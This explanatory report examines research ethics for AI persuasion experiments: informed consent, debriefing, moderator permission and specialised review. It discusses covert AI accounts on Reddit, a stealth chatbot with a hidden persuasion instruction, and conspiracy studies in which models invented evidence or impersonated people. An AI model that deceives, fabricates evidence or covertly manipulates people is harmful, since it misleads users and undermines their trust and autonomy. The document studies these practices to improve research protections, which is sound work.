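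The effect may be smaller outside politics. In a study where people chose a book, Salvi and colleagues found that warning them the chatbot would promote certain products had no significant effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that secretly adapt to people's physical reactions, discusses earlier research that may explain this result. In that research, disclosure changed what people thought of AI-written content more readily than what they selected or shared.

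These results give some researchers a good reason to withhold the aim. If they warn participants, they will underestimate how far a chatbot would move voters who have had no warning. But many studies compare two models or two styles of argument, and researchers can still make that comparison after warning everyone, as long as the warning weakens both versions to a similar degree.

The main drawback of warning participants is that the study may need a larger sample. If a warning halves the effect researchers are trying to measure, they need about four times as many people to detect it equally well. For a 15-minute chat at £12 an hour, going from 500 participants to 2,000 would add £4,500 in payments. That is a real expense for a doctoral student, but the Belmont Report says reviewers should not confuse this kind of inconvenience with invalidating the study.

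Once researchers have given a general warning, also disclosing which way the AI will argue may not distort the results any further. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave one group the general warning and gave another group the same warning plus the direction of the AI's argument. The reductions were 3.2 and 3.5 points, which is not a significant difference, though the experiment, with 1,216 people in three groups, may have been too small to detect a modest one.

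The warnings did not seem to upset people either. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who had seen the chatbot's instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative than the group without a notice did, but they were not significantly angrier and wrote slightly more messages. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two messages about a chatbot's political bias lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to repeat the exercise by 0.20. Because the wording matters, a consent form should explain what the AI may do without suggesting that all such systems are biased.

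Some people may leave a study when they learn more about it. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of the unwarned group dropped out, compared with 10.3% of those who got a general warning and 11.6% of those who also learned the direction of the AI's persuasion. These differences could be due to chance. Researchers usually treat dropouts as a threat to their results, but if the pattern is real, some of these people used the information to refuse, as consent is meant to let them do.

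Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, so the Zurich team's best argument, about what happens when people don't know they are in a study, remains untested. A direct test would need a group that had not consented, but researchers can get closer to ordinary life by asking people to join a study lasting several months and not telling them when the persuasion will happen. The stealth chatbot experiment worked roughly like this, though participants did not agree to a hidden goal. If researchers also asked participants to authorise deception, people could refuse to be misled, and those who joined still would not know which conversation was the experiment.

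## Debriefing and undoing the effect

Researchers who leave something out of a consent form usually promise to explain it at the end. This debriefing has to reveal what they hid, correct anything false the AI said, and let people withdraw their data now that they know what the study was about. In the most thorough test so far, a careful correction more than reversed people's new belief in conspiracy theories within the same session, but the researchers do not report whether the correction's effect lasted.

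### How a debriefing can fail

*Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information*, guidance from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, asks researchers to explain the hypothesis, the deception and why they needed it. Participants who want to finish and get paid may click past this explanation, and even those who read it may not understand it. Even readers whom Salvi and colleagues had warned about sponsored books identified the ones the chatbot had promoted with an average accuracy of only 35%. Researchers can check whether participants understood a debriefing by asking them afterwards what instructions the chatbot had. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of a chatbot that imitated a person, revealed the chatbot's strategies in stages during an interview, so that researchers could hear what people had understood before each new disclosure.

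A correction can fail because it is too vague, or because people remember the false claim and forget the correction. Researchers will notice either failure only if they measure the belief again, preferably after some time. In *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022) found that fewer than 30% of misinformation papers reported any debriefing and that almost no authors had checked whether theirs worked. In *Conducting ethical misinformation research*, Murphy and Greene (2023) still urged the field to adopt and report stronger practices, and described effective debriefing as perhaps the most important.

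In online studies, people can easily lose the chance to withdraw their data. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that someone who closes the browser halfway through misses both the debriefing and the offer to withdraw. Researchers can detect this by comparing how many people started the conversation with how many reached the last page. They can often use the recruitment website to contact people who left early, as Akbulut and colleagues did with private messages in their personalisation study.

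Publishing the data also makes withdrawal harder. Shen and colleagues told participants they could withdraw at any point, but they also released the conversations as a dataset, and they can't recall copies others have downloaded. It would be more honest to give participants a deadline for withdrawing and publish only after it has passed.

### The conspiracy experiments

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. In three of the experiments, the model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

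MIT deemed all four experiments exempt. The consent statement warned participants that information in the study might not be accurate, which was true but somewhat understated. In the first experiment, an automated fact-check rated 26.5% of the AI's claims supporting the conspiracy theories as false. In the fourth, the figure was over 80% for two of the four models, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then received a correction in two stages. They first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation, including the hidden instructions, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

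| Average belief, in points out of 100 | First experiment (GPT-4o without safeguards) | Second experiment (ordinary GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Change after the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Further change after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

(The columns don't add up exactly because the first row adjusts for people's starting beliefs.)

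In the first experiment, average belief rose from about 55 to 69, then fell to 49. In the second, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour began at 49, reached 99 after the AI argued for the theory, and ended at 10. Corrections also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, where Claude Opus 4.6 had raised belief by 23.2 points.

On average, none of the increase remained at the end of the session. But the typical persuasive conversation lasted only five to ten minutes, participants gave all three ratings in one sitting, and Costello and colleagues report no later follow-up. The correction may well last, since three of the same researchers had earlier found that AI conversations could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Unlike participants in that earlier work, however, the people in this study had just heard a convincing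 case for the theory.

Some of the drop may also have come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They had just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them, so keeping a high rating would have been awkward.

The third rating also covered only the theory the participant had discussed. An exploratory analysis of the first experiment found that arguing for one conspiracy theory increased belief in others. Trust in AI also rose in that experiment, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't measure either again after the correction, so a participant could have rejected the discussed theory and still left slightly more inclined to believe others.

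Using an AI to correct participants' beliefs risks introducing new false claims. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories under instructions to be truthful, 4% of its claims were still rated false in a fact-check. It would be sensible to also give participants a short written summary that a person has checked.

If MIT exempted the experiments as benign behavioural interventions, it had to find that they were unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. That finding depended partly on the correction lasting, which the experiments did not test.

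### False beliefs that survive correction

Psychologists have long known that a belief can outlast the evidence for it, which they call belief perseverance. In a typical experiment, described in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people read an invented research summary and two invented case studies suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their job. The researchers then admitted they had made it all up. Some of the belief tends to remain, perhaps because readers have thought of their own reasons why it would be true, and the retraction doesn't remove those reasons. Teaching people about this bias helped, as did presenting arguments for the opposite view. GPT-4o's rebuttals probably worked partly by presenting such arguments.

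A standard debriefing may not undo the effect of misinformation. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, which made them 14.3 percentage points more hesitant about vaccination than a comparison group. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, the difference was still 8.4 points, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. Standard debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

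Clayton and colleagues then tested a fuller debriefing, in which participants saw a detailed fact-check soon after the false content and had to click a button affirming that they knew the content was false. This improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The researchers tested these elements together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes, and they left how long the improvement lasts to future research.

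The wording of the button needs care. One version required people to affirm that "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab." A hurried reader might think this also ruled out an accidental lab leak of a natural virus, which is still in dispute. Researchers should require participants to affirm only that specific claims were false, and only when the researchers are certain that they were.

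People can apparently remember a false claim even when their belief in it declines. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, showed people two invented news stories about COVID-19, corrected each one specifically, and asked them to consent again to the use of their data. A week later, 1,547 of these people saw the same two stories and two new invented ones. They rated the corrected stories slightly less believable than the new ones (averages of 18.9 and 22.1 out of 100), but were more likely to say they remembered the corrected stories from somewhere other than the study. For a story about a dangerous vaccine, 7.1% of people who had seen it before said this, compared with 2.1% of people who had not.

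One story, which claimed that the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing Facebook data, was particularly hard to correct. After a second correction, 21.6% of participants still believed it. Some may have already distrusted the app, and for ethical reasons Greene and Murphy had no uncorrected group to compare them with. The follow-up also reached only 37% of the 4,228 people in the original study. People whom the debriefing had annoyed or failed to convince may have been less willing to leave an email address.

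Correcting an AI's personal advice may be harder than correcting a news story. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who had received manipulative advice from an AI rated the advice about half a standard deviation less accurate after the debriefing. Another group, whose interface had exposed the AI's manipulative tactics, rated the advice even less accurate after the same debriefing and were less willing to rely on it. Telling people afterward that an AI manipulated them may therefore not be enough to make them fully discount its advice.

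### When there is no falsehood to correct

In many persuasion studies, the AI argues for an opinion that reasonable people hold, but it can still change many minds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, 48% of people who had initially opposed the policy they discussed supported it after talking with an AI.

Researchers should not try to change people back if good arguments led them to support a policy. These people have not been harmed, and a debriefing designed to restore their old opinion would be another attempt at persuasion. It might also push them past that opinion, as the correction did in the conspiracy experiments. The overshoot did little harm there because a fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. In a study of rent control, it would leave people on whichever side the debriefing argued for.

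Participants are entitled to know what instructions the AI had. Researchers should also correct any false statements it made and supply important facts it left out. In the third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Only 5.9% of its claims for the theories were rated false in the fact-check, but belief still rose by 4.6 points, apparently because the AI used true facts selectively. A debriefing that listed only false statements would have missed most of that problem.

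If participants made a decision during the study, researchers can let them make it again. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to keep their chosen book or take $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had promoted and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1.2 points among people who had used ordinary search.

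Most of those who had kept a book still wanted it, which is reassuring if they genuinely liked it. But the second choice was also between the book and a dollar, so someone who felt steered towards the wrong novel couldn't return to the catalogue and pick another. Offering the original choice again would have been a better remedy and a better test of whether the chatbot's influence had worn off.

### The stealth chatbot's participants

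Velez and colleagues do not describe a debriefing for either the eight-week basic income experiment or the shorter social media test. They may have debriefed participants without reporting it, and their exemption may have meant that nobody required a debriefing. The omission is surprising because Velez also co-wrote the study by Clayton and colleagues, which showed how poorly ordinary debriefings work.

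The social media test shows why the timing of a debriefing matters. The assistant's one-sided case was still affecting attitudes three weeks later, mainly through beliefs about harm. People who had heard it still agreed less than the comparison group, by 0.13 standard deviations, that too much social media harms young people's mental health. Parents could have acted on their changed beliefs in the meantime, such as when deciding whether to give a child a phone.

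The researchers could hardly have revealed the hidden instruction at that stage, because they were using the same people and the same assistant for the basic income experiment, which began on 5 August. UNC permits a delayed debriefing in such cases if the consent form announces and explains the delay. But the researchers could have corrected the content without revealing the deception by sending everyone, including the comparison group, a short, balanced summary of the research on social media and mental health as soon as the first survey was over.

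An earlier debriefing would have prevented the researchers from measuring how long the uncorrected effect lasted. Researchers can only measure this by leaving people misled, so a committee should ask why they need the answer and how long they intend to wait before correcting it. A debriefing at the final survey, when the overall effect had faded, would still have told people what had happened to them, but it would have come too late to prevent most of the harm.

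The researchers in the basic income experiment had planned another survey four weeks after the final one, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, they did not measure how long the overt conversation's much larger effect lasted.

These participants would have been easy to debrief, since the researchers had their email addresses and could identify the conversations in which the assistant had mentioned basic income. The researchers could have sent a short message that quoted the hidden instruction, gave the dates it was active, and linked to those conversations.

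### Debriefing a public forum

Researchers who run an experiment on a forum can see who received a reply but not who read it, so they don't know everyone they need to debrief, as they would in a survey. The surviving comments from the Reddit experiment come from about 1,500 discussions, so the team could have sent a private message to most of the people who started them. It couldn't have reached people who had since deleted their accounts or readers who never posted.

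The team wanted to announce the experiment to the forum. A public notice is worth posting, but occasional visitors are likely to miss it, and people who see it may not remember which comments they read. A label on each AI comment would also reach people who find the discussion years later. But researchers can't edit comments from a banned account, and if a moderator deletes a comment, its label disappears too, even though earlier readers still remember the story.

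UNC allows a committee to omit a debriefing that would do more harm than the deception. Its example is a student whom researchers selected for being unattractive. Someone who confided in an invented abuse survivor might also be hurt by the truth. But a covert experiment in a public forum is likely to become public anyway, and learning about it from a newspaper would be worse than hearing it from the researchers.

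A committee reviewing a covert experiment on a forum should assume that many readers will never see a correction. It should approve only comments that would be acceptable without one, which rules out invented evidence and false claims to be a survivor.

### A model debriefing

Suppose that people have agreed to be misled in a 15-minute conversation about rent control. The researchers have prepared four false claims, and the AI uses two of them with each participant. Someone who supported rent control at the start could receive this debriefing immediately after rating their opinion again:

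> We told the AI to argue against your view of rent control and gave it two false claims to use, because we want to know whether people notice when an AI makes things up. The AI said that half of landlords in a 2022 survey would sell their properties if the government capped rents, and that Norwich introduced rent control in 2015 and gave it up a year later. We made up both the survey and the Norwich scheme. The AI was right that rent control can reduce the number of homes to let, but it left out that rent control can also help existing tenants stay in their homes. You may still agree with some of its arguments, and we are not asking you to return to your earlier opinion. You can reread the conversation with our corrections here. Until 30 June, you can ask us to delete your answers and messages, and you will keep your payment. If you have a complaint, you can contact the ethics committee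 without going through us. ☐ I understand that the landlord survey and the Norwich scheme were made up.

The researchers should check each transcript for other false claims before sending the participant a corrected copy. They should also send the debriefing through the recruitment website to anyone who started the conversation but did not finish it. People use the box to confirm only the two facts the researchers are sure of, not their opinion of rent control.

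A week later, the researchers would ask all participants to rate all four claims, using Greene and Murphy's design. If the correction worked, participants should believe the two claims they heard no more than the two they didn't. This comparison tests the correction without leaving anyone uncorrected. The follow-up should also ask participants whether the study upset them and whether they would take part in another.

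The sample has to be large enough to detect a failed correction. Suppose 10% of people believe a claim they have never heard. The researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% among those who heard the claim and then read the correction. They should recruit more at the start and pay people for the second survey, since many will not come back. If belief in a corrected claim is still higher among those who heard it, the researchers should send a clearer correction and measure again. Whatever the result, the follow-up will have shown everyone two claims that were new to them, so it must end by correcting all four.

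## Studying online communities with their permission, or without posting in them

Consent forms and debriefings are for participants, but an experiment in a forum also affects other members, who read the comments, and volunteer moderators, who have to deal with them. Researchers can ask the moderators for permission or choose a design that involves no posting in the forum. Moderators have agreed to large randomised experiments before, but no published study appears to have put persuasive AI into a forum with their agreement.

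### What individual consent leaves out

Members of r/ChangeMyView can agree to argue with unlabelled AI accounts and be deceived by them, but their consent doesn't lift the subreddit's ban on such accounts, which everyone else there relies on.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias say the Reddit experiment wronged the people the AI may have manipulated, the marginalised groups it impersonated, the forum, and other researchers, who need the public's trust. Of these, only the people the AI may have manipulated could have signed a consent form.

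Moderators also keep bots out, usually without pay. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program*, Alpert and Adams (2025) point out that the burden of protecting these communities still falls on volunteers. A covert experiment adds to that work, and the researchers don't have to pay the moderators for it.

Reddit's sitewide rules tell users to post authentic content, follow each community's rules and avoid misleading impersonation. A committee should ask who relies on a rule before deciding how much a breach matters. Members of a debating forum rely on a ban on fake people. By contrast, some American researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job-seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that this would not violate the main US anti-hacking law. Those terms mostly protected companies from scrutiny,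 so the researchers had a much better reason to break them.

### Moderators as a community authority

Samia Hurst, the Geneva bioethicist, told Horizons that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authority. The rule was originally meant for rural communities, where researchers would ask local leaders before approaching individuals. Hurst also applies it to schools, where researchers first ask the administration. Hurst thinks online moderators have a similar role because they too protect a shared space and enforce its rules. As a member of an ethics committee, Hurst would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data.

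Moderators can also tell researchers things that a university committee doesn't know, such as that survivors of abuse often post in the forum or that members have just been through a wave of spam.

The comparison with a school has limits. A head teacher has legal duties and answers to parents and an employer. On Reddit, the person who starts a forum becomes its first moderator and can appoint the others, and members usually have no vote. Members can leave a forum more easily than villagers can leave a village, but that doesn't make the moderators their representatives.

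Moderators could also use a veto to block research they dislike. A team studying whether moderators delete one party's posts more often than the other's would need permission from the moderators it was investigating. The moderators of a forum that encourages self-harm could refuse all outside study.

Moderators can't consent on behalf of members. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* argued that a group objecting to a study would first have to show that it has the right to decide for its members.

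These objections are good reasons not to treat permission as a substitute for consent. Even if the moderators agree, the committee still has to decide whether the study meets the conditions for waiving consent. But the objections are a much weaker defence of posting without permission. Like a librarian who stops people shouting, moderators don't need to be elected to enforce a ban on bots.

The veto should be weaker when researchers only read what is already public. The *Researcher Guidelines* in the kernel documentation of Linux, a free operating system, allow anyone to study the developers' public code and mailing lists. But experiments on the developers require full disclosure and each developer's explicit agreement.

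Other communities want more control. Retraction Watch describes a British team that collected posts from r/schizophrenia to study how people experience the diagnosis. The forum required moderators' approval for all research, and the team hadn't asked for it. The researchers published their paper in June 2024 and retracted it after complaints. The moderators then polled members, who chose to keep the approval rule. The poll is a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody elected the moderators, although the people who vote may differ from those who only read.

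A committee could reasonably have allowed that study despite a refusal if it was highly valuable and the risk of identifying anyone was very low. Overriding a refusal to let AI accounts talk to the same people would be much harder to justify.

### The Linux kernel study

The Linux developers wrote their guidelines after becoming the subjects of an experiment. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether outsiders could slip security flaws into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers review it. Wu and Lu designed patches that appeared to fix small problems but would introduce bugs that were harder to see. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" and sent them under false identities.

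A leading computer security conference had accepted their paper before its organisers looked closely at the ethics. According to the IEEE S&P Program Committee's *IEEE S&P’21 Program Committee Statement Regarding The “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021), the researchers sent five patches from the two email addresses. One was unrelated to the study and sent by accident. Another turned out to be valid, and the maintainers accepted it. They rejected the other three, which contained bugs, though not necessarily because they had noticed them. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota counts four patches in the study and says that all four stopped at the review stage. The two accounts disagree about whether the maintainers accepted the valid patch, but agree that no deliberately flawed code got into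 the kernel.

The university's review board considered the study only after the experiment was over. Lu announced the paper online in November 2020, and several people objected that it was an experiment on human beings. The conference chairs asked the authors to consult the board. The board decided that the study was not human subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

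In April 2021, kernel developers received poor-quality patches from another project by the same group, suspected that the deception was continuing, and banned the whole university from contributing. The conference committee then read the board's documents and found that the researchers had told the board too little about the experiment. The committee was also troubled by the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It concluded that the paper violated the Menlo Report, a 2012 American guide that adapts the Belmont principles to computing research.

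Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the conference could vote on retracting it. More than 80 developers helped to re-examine the university's earlier contributions, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, and reversed 37 of more than 150 patches. The university says it sent those earlier patches in good faith. The study therefore took far more of the community's time than reviewing a handful of patches would have.

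It also produced little evidence. If maintainers accepted half of all such patches, they would still reject three in a row one time in eight. The IEEE S&P Program Committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim head of research, defended the board. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), he said it was misguided to apply the board's procedures to computer science experiments and that the department should oversee them. But he agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission. Community permission is most important in cases like this, because a committee that decides a study has no human subjects won't ask about consent, deception or debriefing.

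Wu and Lu had a better excuse than the Reddit team for not asking permission. The Linux maintainers who could have given it were also the subjects of the study, which was not the case on r/ChangeMyView. In their apology, reported in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, Wu and Lu explained that maintainers who knew about the study would have looked out for the patches.

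One way round this is to ask a leader who doesn't review the patches. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) compared this to a senior manager authorising fake phishing emails to test staff, and added that employees have usually accepted such monitoring in their terms of work. Volunteers on a software project haven't accepted any such terms. Wu and Lu (2021) now say that researchers should get community leaders to approve a study's goals and methods beforehand. For an experiment on Linux developers, that would not be enough under the current guidelines, which require each developer to agree.

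### An experiment that moderators agreed to

J. Nathan Matias, who co-wrote the Coalition statement, worked with the moderators of Reddit's r/science on an experiment that he published in 2019 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The forum had about 13 million subscribers, and its moderators removed many jokes, insults and off-topic comments. They wanted to know whether stating the rules at the top of each discussion helped.

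Software randomly chose which new discussions would carry a message listing the rules. Across 2,190 discussions, the message made newcomers' comments more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, which was less predictable because the rules might have put people off.

This field experiment studied people's behaviour in their usual surroundings, at a scale few laboratories could match. The moderators had a reason to help because they could use the findings. The Linux kernel documentation, by contrast, discourages surveys because they take up busy developers' time and give them nothing back.

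The r/science message was truthful and visible, and it served the forum's own purposes. Moderators would find it much harder to agree to AI accounts with invented lives, but they might consider an experiment in which labelled AI accounts reply to half of the new posts for a month. Researchers could then measure whether labelled AI changes minds and whether human members write more or less when it is present, but not how well hidden accounts persuade.

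### Guidance for internet research

The main professional guidance comes from the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international academic society. It published ethical guidelines in 2002 and revised them in 2012 and 2019. The guidelines offer questions for each stage of a project instead of fixed rules. One question in the 2002 version was whether a site had a posted policy that set expectations for researchers. According to the later versions, the more vulnerable a community is, the more researchers must do to protect it.

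Because researchers often can't ask everyone in a large dataset for consent, the 2019 guidelines suggest that they could wait until publication and ask only the few people they want to quote. That works for stored posts, but in a persuasion experiment the request would come too late, because the AI would already have tried to change people's minds.

AoIR does not seem to have issued a formal response to the Reddit experiment or revised its guidelines since. Its *Reminder* (2026), an invitation to a discussion that August, traces the guidelines' history only as far as the 2019 version. Michael Zimmer, who helped write that version, also co-wrote the Coalition statement, which called the Reddit experiment unethical and recommended the AoIR guidelines to reviewers. The research ethics committee of SIGCHI, a large association for research on how people use computers, did publish a reflection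 on the case, *The Ethics of Consent* (2025).

Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2025), in *AoIR Ethics in Action*, describe a survey of 225 internet researchers meant to inform future versions of AoIR's guidelines. They note that studies of online data often fall outside the official definition of human subjects research, which leaves researchers largely on their own. The guidelines are most useful in that situation, but AoIR can't make anyone follow them, so a university committee or journal would have to require researchers to do so.

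### How to ask a forum

A team that wants to post in a forum could proceed in this order:

1. Read the platform's rules, the forum's rules and any policy on research. Write down each rule that the study would break and who relies on it.
2. Approach the moderators before applying for ethics review, while the design can still change. Show them the AI's instructions and some sample replies, and explain what the forum would gain. Attach their answer to the application, including a refusal.
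3. Agree in writing on what members will learn and when, who will answer complaints, and how the moderators can stop the study. They should be able to stop it without giving a reason.
4. Announce the study to members. The notice can give the period and the general purpose without identifying the AI's comments.
5. Let members opt out privately, and have the software check the list before it replies to anyone.
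6. Report the results to the forum in plain language before publishing them, and identify every comment that the AI wrote.

For a study of unlabelled AI replies, the moderators would have to grant an exception to their own rule. The announcement might then read:

> From 1 March to 31 May, university researchers will post some AI-written replies here. The moderators have read the AI's instructions and can stop the study at any time. The AI will not claim to be a person or to have had any experiences. We will not mark its replies during the study, but in June we will list them all and post our results. You can keep the AI from replying to you by sending the word "out" to the study account. Nobody else will see that you have done this.

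The opt-out uses a private message because a public one may not work. After the dispute over the retracted paper, r/schizophrenia introduced a tag that members could display beside their names to refuse research. Nobody used it, and the moderators removed it. Perhaps members were content with the approval rule or didn't want to draw attention to themselves. A private opt-out doesn't protect people who read without posting, so the replies still have to be harmless to anyone who might read them.

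If the moderators refuse, the team should not post. It can try another forum or use a different design.

### Designs that leave the forum alone

Medical researchers sometimes infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare these trials with experiments that deliberately expose people to misinformation or bots. One of the medical standards they describe is that no other method could achieve the same aim, and researchers should document their failed attempts to use one. For an AI persuasion experiment, that would mean considering at least these designs:

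| Design | What it can still answer | What realism it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored posts | Which arguments readers rate as persuasive, and what worked in past debates | The person who held the opinion never answers the AI |
| Purpose-built forum or chatbot | Whether AI changes minds, whether people spot it, and how a group reacts | No shared history, reputations or long-standing members |
| Recruited users on a real platform | How AI messages affect people amid their usual reading | Participants know they are in a study, and other members can't respond to the AI |
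| Simulated people | Which instructions produce false, abusive or dangerous replies | Nobody real is persuaded or hurt |

Using stored posts is the easiest option, and OpenAI did this to compare its models with human debaters. Researchers who use them still have some obligations to the forum, as the r/schizophrenia case showed. Ethics committees seem to review such work rarely. According to Retraction Watch, a 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the Reddit-data papers it examined mentioned a review board or anything similar.

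A purpose-built forum is the best way to study most of what the Zurich team wanted to know. Researchers at Cornell University have built a photo-sharing site where software controls every user except the participant, and used it to study how people respond when they see someone being bullied. A persuasion team could put 100 recruited people and 20 AI accounts in a private debating forum for a month, and recruit experienced moderators to run it. The team could test whether members detect the bots and whether they trust each other less afterwards. Everyone would have consented, and the researchers could debrief them all. However, people may behave differently on a site where they have no friends and no reputation to lose.

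Researchers can also study recruited users on a platform they already know. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues asked 1,256 users of X to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. Increasing or reducing the hostile political content people saw changed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. A similar extension could insert AI-written comments into a consenting person's view of a forum. No other member would see the comments, which would avoid exposing bystanders who had not consented. But a participant who replied would be talking only to the AI, and the researchers would need to check that the platform allowed the extension.

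Simulated people are AI models told to answer as particular individuals would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built a model of each person. The models matched their subjects' survey answers 85% as well as the subjects matched their own answers two weeks later. But predicting someone's opinion is different from predicting whether an argument will change it, so researchers would have to compare a simulation with the human experiment it was meant to replace before trusting it to predict persuasion. It is much safer to use simulations to find bad instructions to the AI before anyone talks to it.

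None of these designs can show how an unsuspecting community responds to hidden AI accounts. Researchers could learn something about this from accounts that other people already run. In 2018, Twitter began releasing archives of government influence campaigns it had found and removed, and Reddit allowed the release of the Zurich team's comments. If platforms regularly shared the AI accounts they catch, along with the replies those accounts received, researchers could study real deception without deceiving anyone themselves. They would miss the accounts that nobody catches, and without random assignment they would struggle to show that a comment changed anyone's mind.

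## Proposals for specialised review

University committees considered the Reddit experiment, the Linux kernel study and the stealth chatbot experiment, one of them only after the study had ended. No committee stopped the researchers from deceiving people who had not agreed to it. Some reformers therefore want a special process for such studies, while others want to give ordinary committees better information or more power.

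| Proposal | Who would review | When | What the reviewers could do | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social challenge standards | Ethics committees with a specialised process | Before the study | Whatever the committee can do now | No |
| Ethics and Society Review | Academics from several disciplines | Before the funder releases a grant | Advise the funder not to pay | Yes, at Stanford since 2020 |
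| Consumer subject review boards | A company's own staff | Before the company studies its customers | Whatever the company allows | Not as proposed, though some AI companies have similar committees |
| AI checklists and expert advisers | Ordinary ethics committees | With the usual application | Ask better questions | Yes, at some American universities |
| Binding faculty review | A university's ordinary committee | Before data collection | Refuse the study | Yes, it is normal in the United States |
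| Publication checks | Journals and conferences | Usually after the study | Reject the paper | Yes |

The proposals in this section are all for broader schemes that would cover AI persuasion experiments. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a board devoted to such experiments.

### Borrowing from infection trials

Sen and colleagues compared online experiments with trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They use the term "social challenge studies" for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to a risk, such as deception or loss of privacy, to learn from what happens. Their examples include misinformation surveys, social media bots and the Linux patches. They suggest that ethics committees set up a specialised review process like those in medicine.

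The comparison is useful because researchers in both fields cause the exposure they want to study. They need to justify the exposure itself, because they can't treat the harm as an unlucky side effect.

Sen and colleagues concede that social researchers could rarely meet the medical standard of having no other method, because they can nearly always use a simulation or existing data. They would ask instead whether the alternative gives knowledge of the same validity, scale and realism. This test is more workable but perhaps too easy to pass, since no alternative is quite as realistic as a live forum. The Reddit team could have passed it by pointing to the realism of r/ChangeMyView. A committee should also ask how much the extra realism is likely to change the results.

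Another medical standard is to use the lowest dose of the pathogen that will work. In a persuasion experiment, researchers would limit how often, how intensely and for how long people are exposed to harmful content. This standard would have changed the Reddit experiment considerably. If AI comments really earned deltas 17% of the time, about 50 usable posts would have given the team a better than 90% chance of showing that AI comments beat the human rate of 3%. Allowing for deleted posts, the team would have needed to comment on roughly 110, but it commented on 1,061. The team couldn't have known the true rate beforehand, but it could have checked the results in stages. Its main justification for continuing would then have been to compare different kinds of AI comment, including those based on profiles of users.

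The analogy with medical trials that infect volunteers is weaker for risks to third parties. Doctors can isolate the volunteers until they are no longer infectious, but someone who hears a false claim in an experiment can repeat it to others. Sen and colleagues suggest working with platforms to run experiments in spaces closed to other users. They also want researchers to consult the affected community, more extensively when the risk is greater, and revise the design in response. If researchers can't get consent from individuals, Sen and colleagues say they should seek approval from the platform or the moderators, which the Reddit team would not have received.

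The analogy also fails on measurement, because researchers can count the viruses in a dose but have no equivalent unit for persuasion, and a chatbot adapts what it says to each person. Medical researchers generally choose healthy young adults, whereas Sen and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what a "healthy" participant would be online. They describe a study in which Clifford and Sullivan tried to measure the effect of exposure by asking members of a survey panel 18 questions about conspiracy theories and following them for weeks. Belief in the theories rose by 3%, mainly when people were asked only whether they agreed. The effect mostly disappeared when the question also offered another explanation, so the form of an exposure may matter as much as its size.

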